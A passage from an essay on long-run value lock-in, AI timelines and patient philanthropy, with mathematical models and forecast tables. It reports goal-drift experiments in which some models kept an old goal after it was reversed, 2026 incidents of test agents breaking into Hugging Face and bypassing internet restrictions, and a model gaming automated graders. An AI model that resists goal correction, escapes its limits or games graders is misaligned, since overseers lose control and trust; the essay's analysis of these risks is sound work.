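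Finally, the institution must prevent people from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case in which a separate AI watches each person all the time. They estimate that renting hardware comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year. In the past, the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. They expect far less surveillance to be enough, because the institution mainly needs to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or founding rival civilisations in space.

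They regard the steps about storing information and resisting disruption as solid, and are less certain about the steps that involve giving an AI the right goals and preserving them. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. This claim is about what would be possible, and they say little about whether anyone would create such a society.

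### Long lives, designed successors and distant stars

*Persistent Path-Dependence* adds several other ways people could keep control. One is to avoid dying. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without interference from abroad.

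People who accept death could still choose what their successors want. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose designers will choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to be loyal. Democracies could also stop making moral progress once each generation can design the next, if that progress happens largely because young people reject their elders' views.

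People may also become able to make precise changes to their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to be unable to doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some changes would remove the motive to reverse them. For example, someone who makes themselves want to obey a teacher, and want to keep that desire, would have no reason to undo the change.

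MacAskill also expects fewer outside shocks. At what he calls technological maturity, when people have invented nearly everything that can be invented, no new weapon or medium will upset the established order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a single country could make an irrevocable threat, such as a commitment to retaliate against an attack even if doing so also hurt its own people.

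Space settlement could also make early choices permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first can keep them. If the first to arrive were allowed to claim them, the most powerful groups at the time would gain almost all resources, while an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen soon after AGI, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and the other galaxies we can reach would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. But for the first owners to keep their star systems permanently, the defensive advantage would have to survive every later invention. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways past them.

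### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need all this technology at the start. In MacAskill's earlier example, 10 secure years lead to 20 and then to 40, so the leaders keep extending their power even though they could not have made it permanent at first. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The doubling alone does not give the leaders a good chance of lasting indefinitely. The risk per period must also fall, as in the earlier calculation, where it halved each century. If the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, they have about a 17 percent chance of getting through the 17 periods needed to pass a million years. That is still far better than a 10 percent risk in every decade, which would leave them only a 35 percent chance of lasting one century.

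Finnveden and colleagues add that a gradual process is easier to begin. The leaders can spread the effort over centuries and don't have to decide at the start exactly what to make permanent. They might first protect themselves and only later make particular laws permanent. The process could therefore become irreversible well before anyone can build an AI that enforces a constitution indefinitely.

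MacAskill thinks it may be possible to begin such a process now, and that someone may already have done so. If the United States led the world into the age of AGI and built AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, its founders would have influenced the distant future through the Constitution they wrote in 1787. But they could not have foreseen most of the very long chain of events involved.

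The evidence for the argument is uneven. Historians can document why regimes fell, and engineers routinely use error correction. Researchers can test whether AI systems keep their goals, but so far only on short tasks. Several other claims rest on argument alone, including that one power will dominate after AGI, that people will be able to design loyal successors or make their own beliefs permanent, that invention will run out, and that settled star systems will be easy to defend. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to lock-in, notes that there is little empirical work even on coups that use AI.

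### Would the AI keep its goals?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that living forever does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change. Software doesn't age, but it also changes and tends to stop working well over time. He also doubts that an AGI's values would be separate enough from the rest of its thinking to stay fixed while it learned.

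The comparison with software applies to systems in use. People rewrite programs because the computers and users around them change, even though an archived copy can stay identical for decades. Restarting the original AGI is meant to solve this problem, but the original would know nothing about the intervening centuries. Someone would have to brief it, and the briefing might change its judgement.

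Experiments with current AI systems suggest this is a real weakness. *Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift in AI agents, found that all the agents tested tended to drift further from their instructions in long tasks where they had to adapt and came under pressure to do something else. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while receiving messages and news encouraging it to favour the environment. They kept to their goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations.

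Menon and colleagues then had the models take over from an older model that had already drifted. Several adopted its behaviour, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the stock-trading test. Others could identify the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. In another test, the researchers replaced the original instructions with the opposite goal, and two models kept pursuing the old one. This is also a kind of stability, but it wouldn't be much use to an institution that needed to correct a mistake.

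These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, ran for a few dozen steps, and had none of the supervision that Finnveden and colleagues propose, so they can't show what will be possible in a century. They do show that a system can hold its goal under direct pressure but lose it when it reads another system's record. A restarted AGI would have to read roughly that kind of record.

Voting among copies would remove random errors but not shared ones. If 101 copies each have an independent 10 percent chance of changing their minds, a majority will practically never do so, but voting makes no difference if one argument has a 10 percent chance of persuading them all. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes a related problem in simulations where language models played people with assigned values. By its stricter measure, the values of only 1.9 percent of these characters drifted with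 the most stable model, and 6.4 percent with the least stable. Yet the spread of values across the population was distorted, and many characters who were supposed to balance concern for security with concern for self-expression came out more concerned with security. Checking individuals for drift could miss a change like this.

Each time an AI is replaced by a better one, the new system may fail to keep the old one's goal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would never help it trample on other countries. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee, and doing this over many generations would presumably be harder than controlling one system. If each handover has a 99 percent chance of preserving the goal, the goal has only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred handovers. An institution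 could avoid the problem by never improving its AI, but only if nobody else could build something better.

The future could be locked in even if people fail to align AGI. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people deploy AGI without learning to align it, AI systems with unintended goals will end up in charge. They leave aside whether those systems could keep their own goals stable.

### Would rivals upset the order?

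Hanson's other main objection is that stable values do not give a being control of the world, since many immortal beings could go on competing. He thinks only one scenario comes close to producing permanent rule, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he doubts that this will happen. He also expects even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Its rule would then not be strictly permanent, but it could last about a thousand times as long as the future in the earlier donor example.

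Karnofsky thinks competition is the source of change most likely to remain. He gives three reasons it might end: the first developer of advanced AI might gain a lead equivalent to centuries of research, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might be easy to defend. He calls his discussion of lock-in a weak point in his wider case that this is the most important century, but he thinks most of that case holds without it, because people would still be handing the world over to something very different from themselves.

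If competition continues, the future may still be predictable. The most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings might gradually take over most of the galaxy, in which case it would matter much less who started out in charge. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly suggested that natural selection would operate among lasting institutions with conflicting values.

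Finnveden and colleagues reply that values may have little effect on who wins. A group that wants to build monasteries and one that wants to build casinos could use AI systems that are equally good at gathering resources, and pursue their aims later. This works only if neither group has to devote many resources to its aims in the meantime. A society that insisted on short working days or slow, democratic decisions might fall behind one that didn't.

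Hanson warns that trying to prevent a bad lock-in could cause one. MacAskill wants humanity to avoid irreversible decisions until it has reflected for a long time, and to limit competition that would otherwise favour the most aggressive values. A central power strong enough to do this might also be strong enough to stop values from changing, and Hanson thinks it would make values converge faster than competition would.

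### Changing minds and converging values

People who could make their values permanent might prefer not to. A dictator could give up power or reconsider, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could never change. An institution can also be stable in every respect except one, for example by resisting coups but still obeying elections.

MacAskill thinks history gives reason to expect attempts at lock-in. Pope Innocent III began a crusade in 1209 to eliminate the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Leaders who could live for centuries would also have a selfish motive to keep power. Examples like this crusade show that rulers often try to suppress other values, but they are weaker evidence that a ruler would give up his own freedom to change his mind.

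Karnofsky adds that a society that rejects lock-in can still adopt it later, but may never be able to reverse it once adopted. As in Shulman's earlier example, even a small yearly chance of adopting it becomes a near certainty over several thousand years. A lasting safeguard could reduce that chance, but it would itself have to make some part of the political order permanent.

Another objection to the whole argument is that everyone may end up with similar values anyway. If careful thinkers eventually discover moral truths, it matters less who holds power first. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions willing to accept any conclusion philosophy leads them to might converge. Their claim that very different values could last would then apply only to institutions that refuse to investigate some questions.

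Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting people to converge on promoting what is in fact good, even under reasonably favourable conditions. It holds that neither present moral agreement nor past moral progress is sufficient reason for optimism. An early lock-in could also prevent convergence by stopping the reflection that would lead to it.

AI might slow such reflection even if nobody planned it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have an AI assistant. The assistant learns its user's values and pulls the user back towards its picture of them, while changing circumstances reward new values. They conclude that an assistant that strongly reinforces an outdated picture can keep people from adapting. If we leave out random changes and the influence of other people, their equations imply that,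 when circumstances change steadily, values trail behind by

gap = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

where v is the speed at which circumstances change, w is how fast people learn from them, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, people lag five times as far behind as they would without an assistant. With a λ of 0.2, they lag only twice as far behind. In this simplified version, the gap stays constant as long as the assistant keeps learning, so values are delayed rather than fixed. If the assistant never updates, the gap keeps growing.

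*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models beliefs instead of values and finds a sharper threshold. People and AI systems learn from one another, and their shared beliefs approach the truth if their trust in each other is low enough. The critical point is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

where N is the number of participants and the two λs measure trust in each direction. With 101 participants, a trust of 0.1 each way is enough to reach it. When the left-hand side was 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.1, they settled on a falsehood in all 15 simulations. Both models show how feedback could entrench mistakes, but neither is evidence that real societies would stay stuck for millions of years.

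*Thoughts on William MacAskill's “Better Futures”* finds the case for persistence surprisingly robust, but argues that MacAskill gives no evidence that the effects on value would be predictable, which is a condition he sets himself. Immortal rulers, for instance, might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser than mortal ones.

The objection is fair for immortality but less so for dictatorship. MacAskill argues that anyone who seized power over the whole world would be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that no one could make them listen to criticism. There have been no global dictators to test this against. Still, his argument gives people a reason to oppose one-person rule without having to guess what a particular ruler would do with the resources of space.

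## Is the AI branch point now, and can it be steered?

The claim that the AI branch point is now has three parts. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, is near. The second is that its arrival will be decisive, because far fewer long-run outcomes will be possible afterwards. The third is that people can act now to affect which outcome happens. Even if advanced AI could make early choices permanent, it may be a long way off, and people alive today may have no way to influence which choices become permanent.

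Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 might think it will spread slowly, as electricity did, and leave the long-run future as open as before. Someone else might expect AGI to determine the long-run future but believe that nobody can slow or redirect it.

Karnofsky makes all three claims in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 essay series. He thinks there is a good chance that technologies developed this century will mean humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events, and that this is our last chance to shape the change. Whatever replaces us, perhaps AI with unintended goals or people whose minds run on computers, could fill the galaxy with stable civilisations that last for billions of years. He does not know whether this would be good or bad, but thinks it could go many different ways.

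He put the chance of AI that can automate scientific and technological research by 2100 at about two in three. If it arrives, he thought there was at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in events, and if that happened, at least an even chance of a stable civilisation across the galaxy. The chance of all three is therefore at least one in six. He did not estimate how much anyone's efforts could improve the result, which is the figure a donor most needs.

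### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make a more detailed case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the work AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year models need roughly a tenth as much computing to do the same work, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing to run them. If AI systems one day did as much research as all human researchers, and the trend continued for another year, total research effort would become 13 times as large.

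MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort grows about 600 times faster than human effort, based on growth rates of 2,400 percent and 4 percent a year. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. AI effort doubles in about two and a half months and human effort in about 18 years, a ratio of about 80. That difference is still large enough to support their conclusion that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They accept that progress would be slower in fields that depend on long or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

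MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the growth in computing to run into limits on power and chips within about ten years. Progress could continue beyond that if AI systems discovered better algorithms, which would make them better at finding further improvements. This loop keeps accelerating only if every doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. If one generation of AI produces a successor that performs twice as well, but that successor achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement, the process soon fades. They think the chance of accelerating progress is roughly even.

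To show why speed matters, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if the administration had been forced to decide in 24 hours, it would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks." A faster world would also bring decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space in quick succession. They therefore expect several branch points, of which the risk of an AI takeover is only one.

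### How near is it?

The most widely cited evidence on timing is from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because a newer model had already reached about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks that long, so the 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had estimated another model's horizon at 16 hours or more and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

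Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company can train a model on programming and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but it has no such check for whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

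iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on its own research. Its agents now complete 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. They now do better on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can do at a given success rate has roughly doubled in about eight months. But they still fail at more than half of the shorter tasks, so the 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably below four hours, whereas METR's tests gave 16 or more.

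Even these figures are hard to interpret, because OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models. OpenAI's specialists said that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard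 the institute expects of its employees. These results are good evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, but weaker evidence that AGI is distant, since performance on OpenAI's tasks is also improving quickly.

The most striking evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine unreleased models and internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On that estimate, progress without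 AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae also notes METR's warnings that the index covers easily verified tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's own figures show much less acceleration. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. That is 17 percent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the two estimates cover different periods and sets of models.

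People draw very different conclusions from this. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. The median expert on a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

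On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, people predict when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, the system must pass robotics tests as well as intellectual ones.

| Source | What it concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (2025) | AI takes over AI research, in a scenario | 2027 |
| OpenAI's target (2026) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus (February 2025) | First general AI system | Mid-2030 |
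| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Karnofsky (2021) | Even chance of AI that automates research | 2060 |

The dates are for different events, which explains some of the spread. Still, it is odd that over 17 months the Metaculus forecast moved about two years later while AI systems were improving fast. This evidence doesn't justify confidence in any particular decade. But even a tenth of the probability in the earliest forecasts would make the chance that AI transforms research within a few years too large to ignore.

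### Would its arrival be decisive?

The best-known case against AI being a branch point now is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world over decades, and about as much as electricity or the internet did. The change will be slow, they argue, because new methods have to be turned into products that work reliably, and organisations then have to change how they operate. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

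If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to notice mistakes and correct them, and no single moment will decide much. The gap between METR's tests and real work supports their view. But the people who build AI are also the quickest to adopt it. iXBT reports that the median OpenAI researcher's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work every day, up from half a day, at a cost of about $2,400. AI could therefore transform AI research while hospitals and law firms are still deciding how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better models give nobody control over the world until someone uses them outside the laboratory, and that rivals, regulators and the public can object at that stage.

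*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a similar point about scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI. It argues that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the loss of control but leave out feedback that slows it, such as public opposition. People may also react to the expectation of advanced AI, so the greatest upheaval could come before the technology does. This makes the timing and form of a branch point harder to predict, but it doesn't make one less likely, since an upheaval could bring to power someone who wants to make their rule permanent.

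Another critic doubts that growth will accelerate at all. He pointed out to Karnofsky that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its annual growth has fallen from about 6 percent to about 3. He said that three doublings had brought faster growth at every earlier stage of history. Karnofsky agreed that this was important and said it made him less confident that growth would become explosive. He expects explosive growth mainly because of what AI in particular might do.

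Even a vast transformation might not be the last. A reader asked Karnofsky how many more revolutions as large as the industrial one people should expect before a stable galactic civilisation exists. If there will be ten in all, including AI, and each is equally likely to be the most important, AI has a 10 percent chance. Someone else replied that AI might speed up history so much that most of the later revolutions happen in the same century. If the chance of that is 50 percent, and this century would then certainly be the most important, the century's chance rises to 55 percent.

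The reader added that the answer should make little difference to what people do now. That is mostly right for someone choosing between AI and another present problem, since AI could be the most important thing happening this century even if something bigger comes later. But the answer matters to a donor who could save money for the later revolution.

The same reader suggested that earlier periods, such as the world wars or the Cold War, may have offered better opportunities to influence how AI develops. Karnofsky answered that the effects of actions then were too chaotic to predict, a problem the hunter-gatherer also faced.

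### MacAskill's two positions

MacAskill's own views show how easily people can talk past one another on this question. In his chapter on the hinge of history, published in final form in 2022, he found it quite unlikely that we are among the very most influential people ever. Yet his 2025 essay for Forethought expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or AI takeover, which would include how people divide up space and whether one group comes to dominate the world.

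These estimates measure different things, because how much a century settles differs from how much influence it offers. This century could settle a great deal, yet one more donor might make little difference, either because nobody can steer the outcome or because so many people are already trying to. A later century might settle less and still offer better opportunities if people then knew far more about what to aim for. A fall of a third in the variance also leaves most of the future open, since the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, would drop by only 18 percent.

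Still, the two positions are harder to reconcile than this suggests. The expected reductions in variance from this century and all later ones cannot add up to more than the total variance. If this century accounts for a third of the total, at most one later century can account for more, so this century would rank first or second. In 2019 MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential century at no more than 1 percent. To hold both views, he would have to think that later people will be much better placed to act, even though less will be left to decide.

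He also seems more willing to rely on informal arguments, which his chapter treated as too weak. The later essay uses several, along with a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2045. The chapter tested a narrower claim, but anyone who accepts the newer estimate should no longer be very surprised that important decisions are happening now.

### Who had a lever in 2026?

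Whether people can steer AI development is now partly a practical question. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

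On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed.

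Later that month, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India quotes the company's promise to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters then reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

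On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

These events show that a few executives can stop work on the most advanced models within days, which disproves the strongest version of the view that nobody can slow AI down. OpenAI's leaders did not need a law, a treaty or their rivals' agreement. In Soifer's terms, the break-in was a permissive condition because it eased the usual pressure to keep going, and the decision to stop was a productive condition. Others had far less direct control. METR could examine Anthropic's data but not publish what Anthropic wanted to keep secret, and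 supporters of a slowdown outside the companies could only try to persuade. Trump could have asked Congress for binding rules but chose not to.

The direct effects were small. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a complete two-week pause would leave it about 8 percent shorter than without the pause, and OpenAI's August pause was only partial. A short pause can still help if engineers use it to fix something, and OpenAI presumably improved its controls, although outsiders can't tell by how much. Shelving the release may also have protected users from a model that would have gone beyond its instructions.

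### Will the restraint last?

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved the previous version. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model beats Anthropic's best on a test of professional work, at about 5 percent of the cost. OpenAI may have solved the problem in those seven weeks, but Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the new model still seems "pretty misaligned" because it often does what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. He is one critic describing his impressions and those of other users. The speed of the release suggests that competition resumed quickly.

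Anthropic's record is also mixed. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, including the day Amodei published his essay, and by October Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, and Anthropic had committed itself only to admitting evaluators, so the speedup did not break a promise. But it shows that one company's support for a slowdown changes little by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's review, and Newsroom America reports that the sale has since been a great success. The new shareholders are unlikely to welcome a long pause.

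Outsiders' access may outlast the pauses, because a company gives up less by granting it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended removing so much evidence from METR's report by saying that the evidence could show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal means the public has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR depends on Anthropic to keep inviting it.

Companies can also tie their decisions to warning thresholds they set in advance, but this works only if people can tell when a model has crossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, after Anthropic had trained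 more capable models.

The restraint of 2026 therefore looks more like a series of reactions to incidents than a change in companies' incentives. Another serious incident would probably produce another pause. For restraint to last without further incidents, something would have to deter companies from abandoning it, such as a law or an agreement that rivals could verify. The accord is neither, but it could make a law easier to pass later because the companies have already accepted auditors in principle.

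MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave every problem for a future superintelligence to solve, because some agreements are feasible only before it arrives. For example, countries might agree to share power while they don't yet know which of them will lead, but a country that has already won has little reason to. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies so that no single group can gain control. Auditors and internal controls might make each company safer, but they do little to determine who would hold power if one succeeded.

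## Spending now or saving for a later moment

If some agreements about AI are feasible only before a superintelligence exists, donors who want to support them have to spend the money before then. Many other projects have no such deadline, and a donor who waits will have more to give. Donors therefore have to compare this year's best grant with what a larger sum might do later.

### The case for waiting

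At the 5 percent real return that MacAskill assumes, $1 million becomes about $17 billion in 200 years. American shares have returned about 7 percent a year after inflation over the past century, and at that rate $1 million would become roughly $750 billion. The economist Philip Trammell cites the higher rate in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He uses a lower rate in his own calculations, partly because some countries' markets, including Russia's, fell to nothing, and an investor a century ago could not have known which countries to avoid.

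The growth of invested money is useful only if the cost of doing good rises more slowly. Trammell expects this because most people are impatient. Suppose that giving someone a certain benefit will cost 4 percent more next year, and that most people care 2 percent less about next year than about this one. They would lend at 4 percent if they cared equally about both years, but because they are impatient, they ask for 6. A donor who does care equally about both years can invest at 6 percent and gain the difference, which over 200 years multiplies the good they can do about 45 times. Land prices show the same impatience. A hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys land and leases it out for a century pays only a tenth of the price for all the years after that.

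Trammell tested the argument on a case that seems to strongly favor spending now. He imagined that in 279 years nobody is poor, and the fund gives its money to ordinary investors in rich countries, who are 250 times richer than their counterparts today. At a return of 4.4 percent a year, the fund would be 165,000 times larger, and he calculates that it would do slightly more for human welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. He doesn't recommend this plan. The result assumes that extra money keeps making very rich people a little happier, and that helping the badly off has no special importance.

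*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* replies that if a donor gave $10 billion to poor people through GiveDirectly, and they invested it at 7 percent, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. A fund that invests on their behalf therefore has no advantage in growth, and if the recipients would rather spend the money, they presumably have good reasons. Trammell could answer that people care less about their descendants than an impartial donor would. This disagreement about whose preferences should count hardly affects work on existential risk, because the people who would benefit most have not been born and cannot invest anything. That work lacks evidence about costs, and *A simple case for patient philanthropy* concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

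People in the future should also know more than we do. In MacAskill's earlier example, raising the chance of using money well from 60 to 80 percent adds about as much value as six years of growth at 5 percent. Knowledge matters much more when it reveals options that nobody had before. A donor in 1820, for example, could not have paid for malaria nets or known that mosquitoes carry the disease.

### How much to spend now

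In Trammell's model, as MacAskill describes it, the expected good done at any time depends on how much people spend, how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, and how influential that time is. A version with only two dates shows how these factors combine.

Suppose that a group of funders spends an amount x now and invests the rest. By the later date the investment has grown by a factor of R, and they spend all of it, an amount y. Influence is a₁ now and a₂ later, measured at the same level of spending, and p is the chance that the money survives and can still make a difference. The next dollar then does this much expected good:

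spent now: a₁ / x^η

saved and spent later: p × a₂ × R / y^η

The number η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. If η is 1, doubling the amount spent halves the good that the next dollar does, and if η is 2, it cuts it to a quarter. Under the best plan the two expressions are equal, because otherwise the funders could do more good by moving a dollar from one date to the other. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

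y / x = (p × a₂ × R / a₁)^(1/η)

When η is 1, the share of the money to spend now is

a₁ / (a₁ + p × a₂)

The growth factor cancels out of this formula. A higher return gives the funders more money later, but each later dollar then does proportionally less good.

If the present is three times as influential as the later date and saved money has an even chance of being useful, the funders should spend 3/(3 + 0.5), or 86 percent, now. If the later date is five times as influential as the present and p is 0.8, they should spend 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, now. Making the later date six times as influential lowers that share only to 17 percent, while keeping it at five times and halving p to 0.4 raises the share to 33 percent. The table shows how the share changes if returns diminish faster or more slowly, for savings that grow sevenfold, which takes about 40 years at 5 percent.

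| | Share to spend now if η = 0.5 | If η = 1 | If η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now three times as influential, p = 0.5 | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| Both dates equally influential, p = 0.8 | 18% | 56% | 75% |
| Later date five times as influential, p = 0.8 | 1% | 20% | 57% |

Funders who are confident that the present matters more can nearly ignore η. For other funders, η matters as much as which date is more influential, and nobody has measured it for work on the long-run future.

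Real funders can spend something every year. Trammell solves that version in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2024), starting from a standard result about how quickly a household should use up its savings. If influence stays constant, the best share to spend each year is

(r × η − r + δ) / η

where r is the yearly return and δ (delta) is the rate at which the future counts for less. For a household δ is impatience. Patient donors set δ equal to the yearly chance that their money becomes useless, and *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* uses the formula in this way. With a 5 percent return and a δ of 1 percent, a fund should spend 1 percent a year if η is 1, and 3 percent if η is 2. If η is 0.5 the answer is negative and there is no best plan, since whatever year the fund chooses to start spending, it would do better to wait for another.

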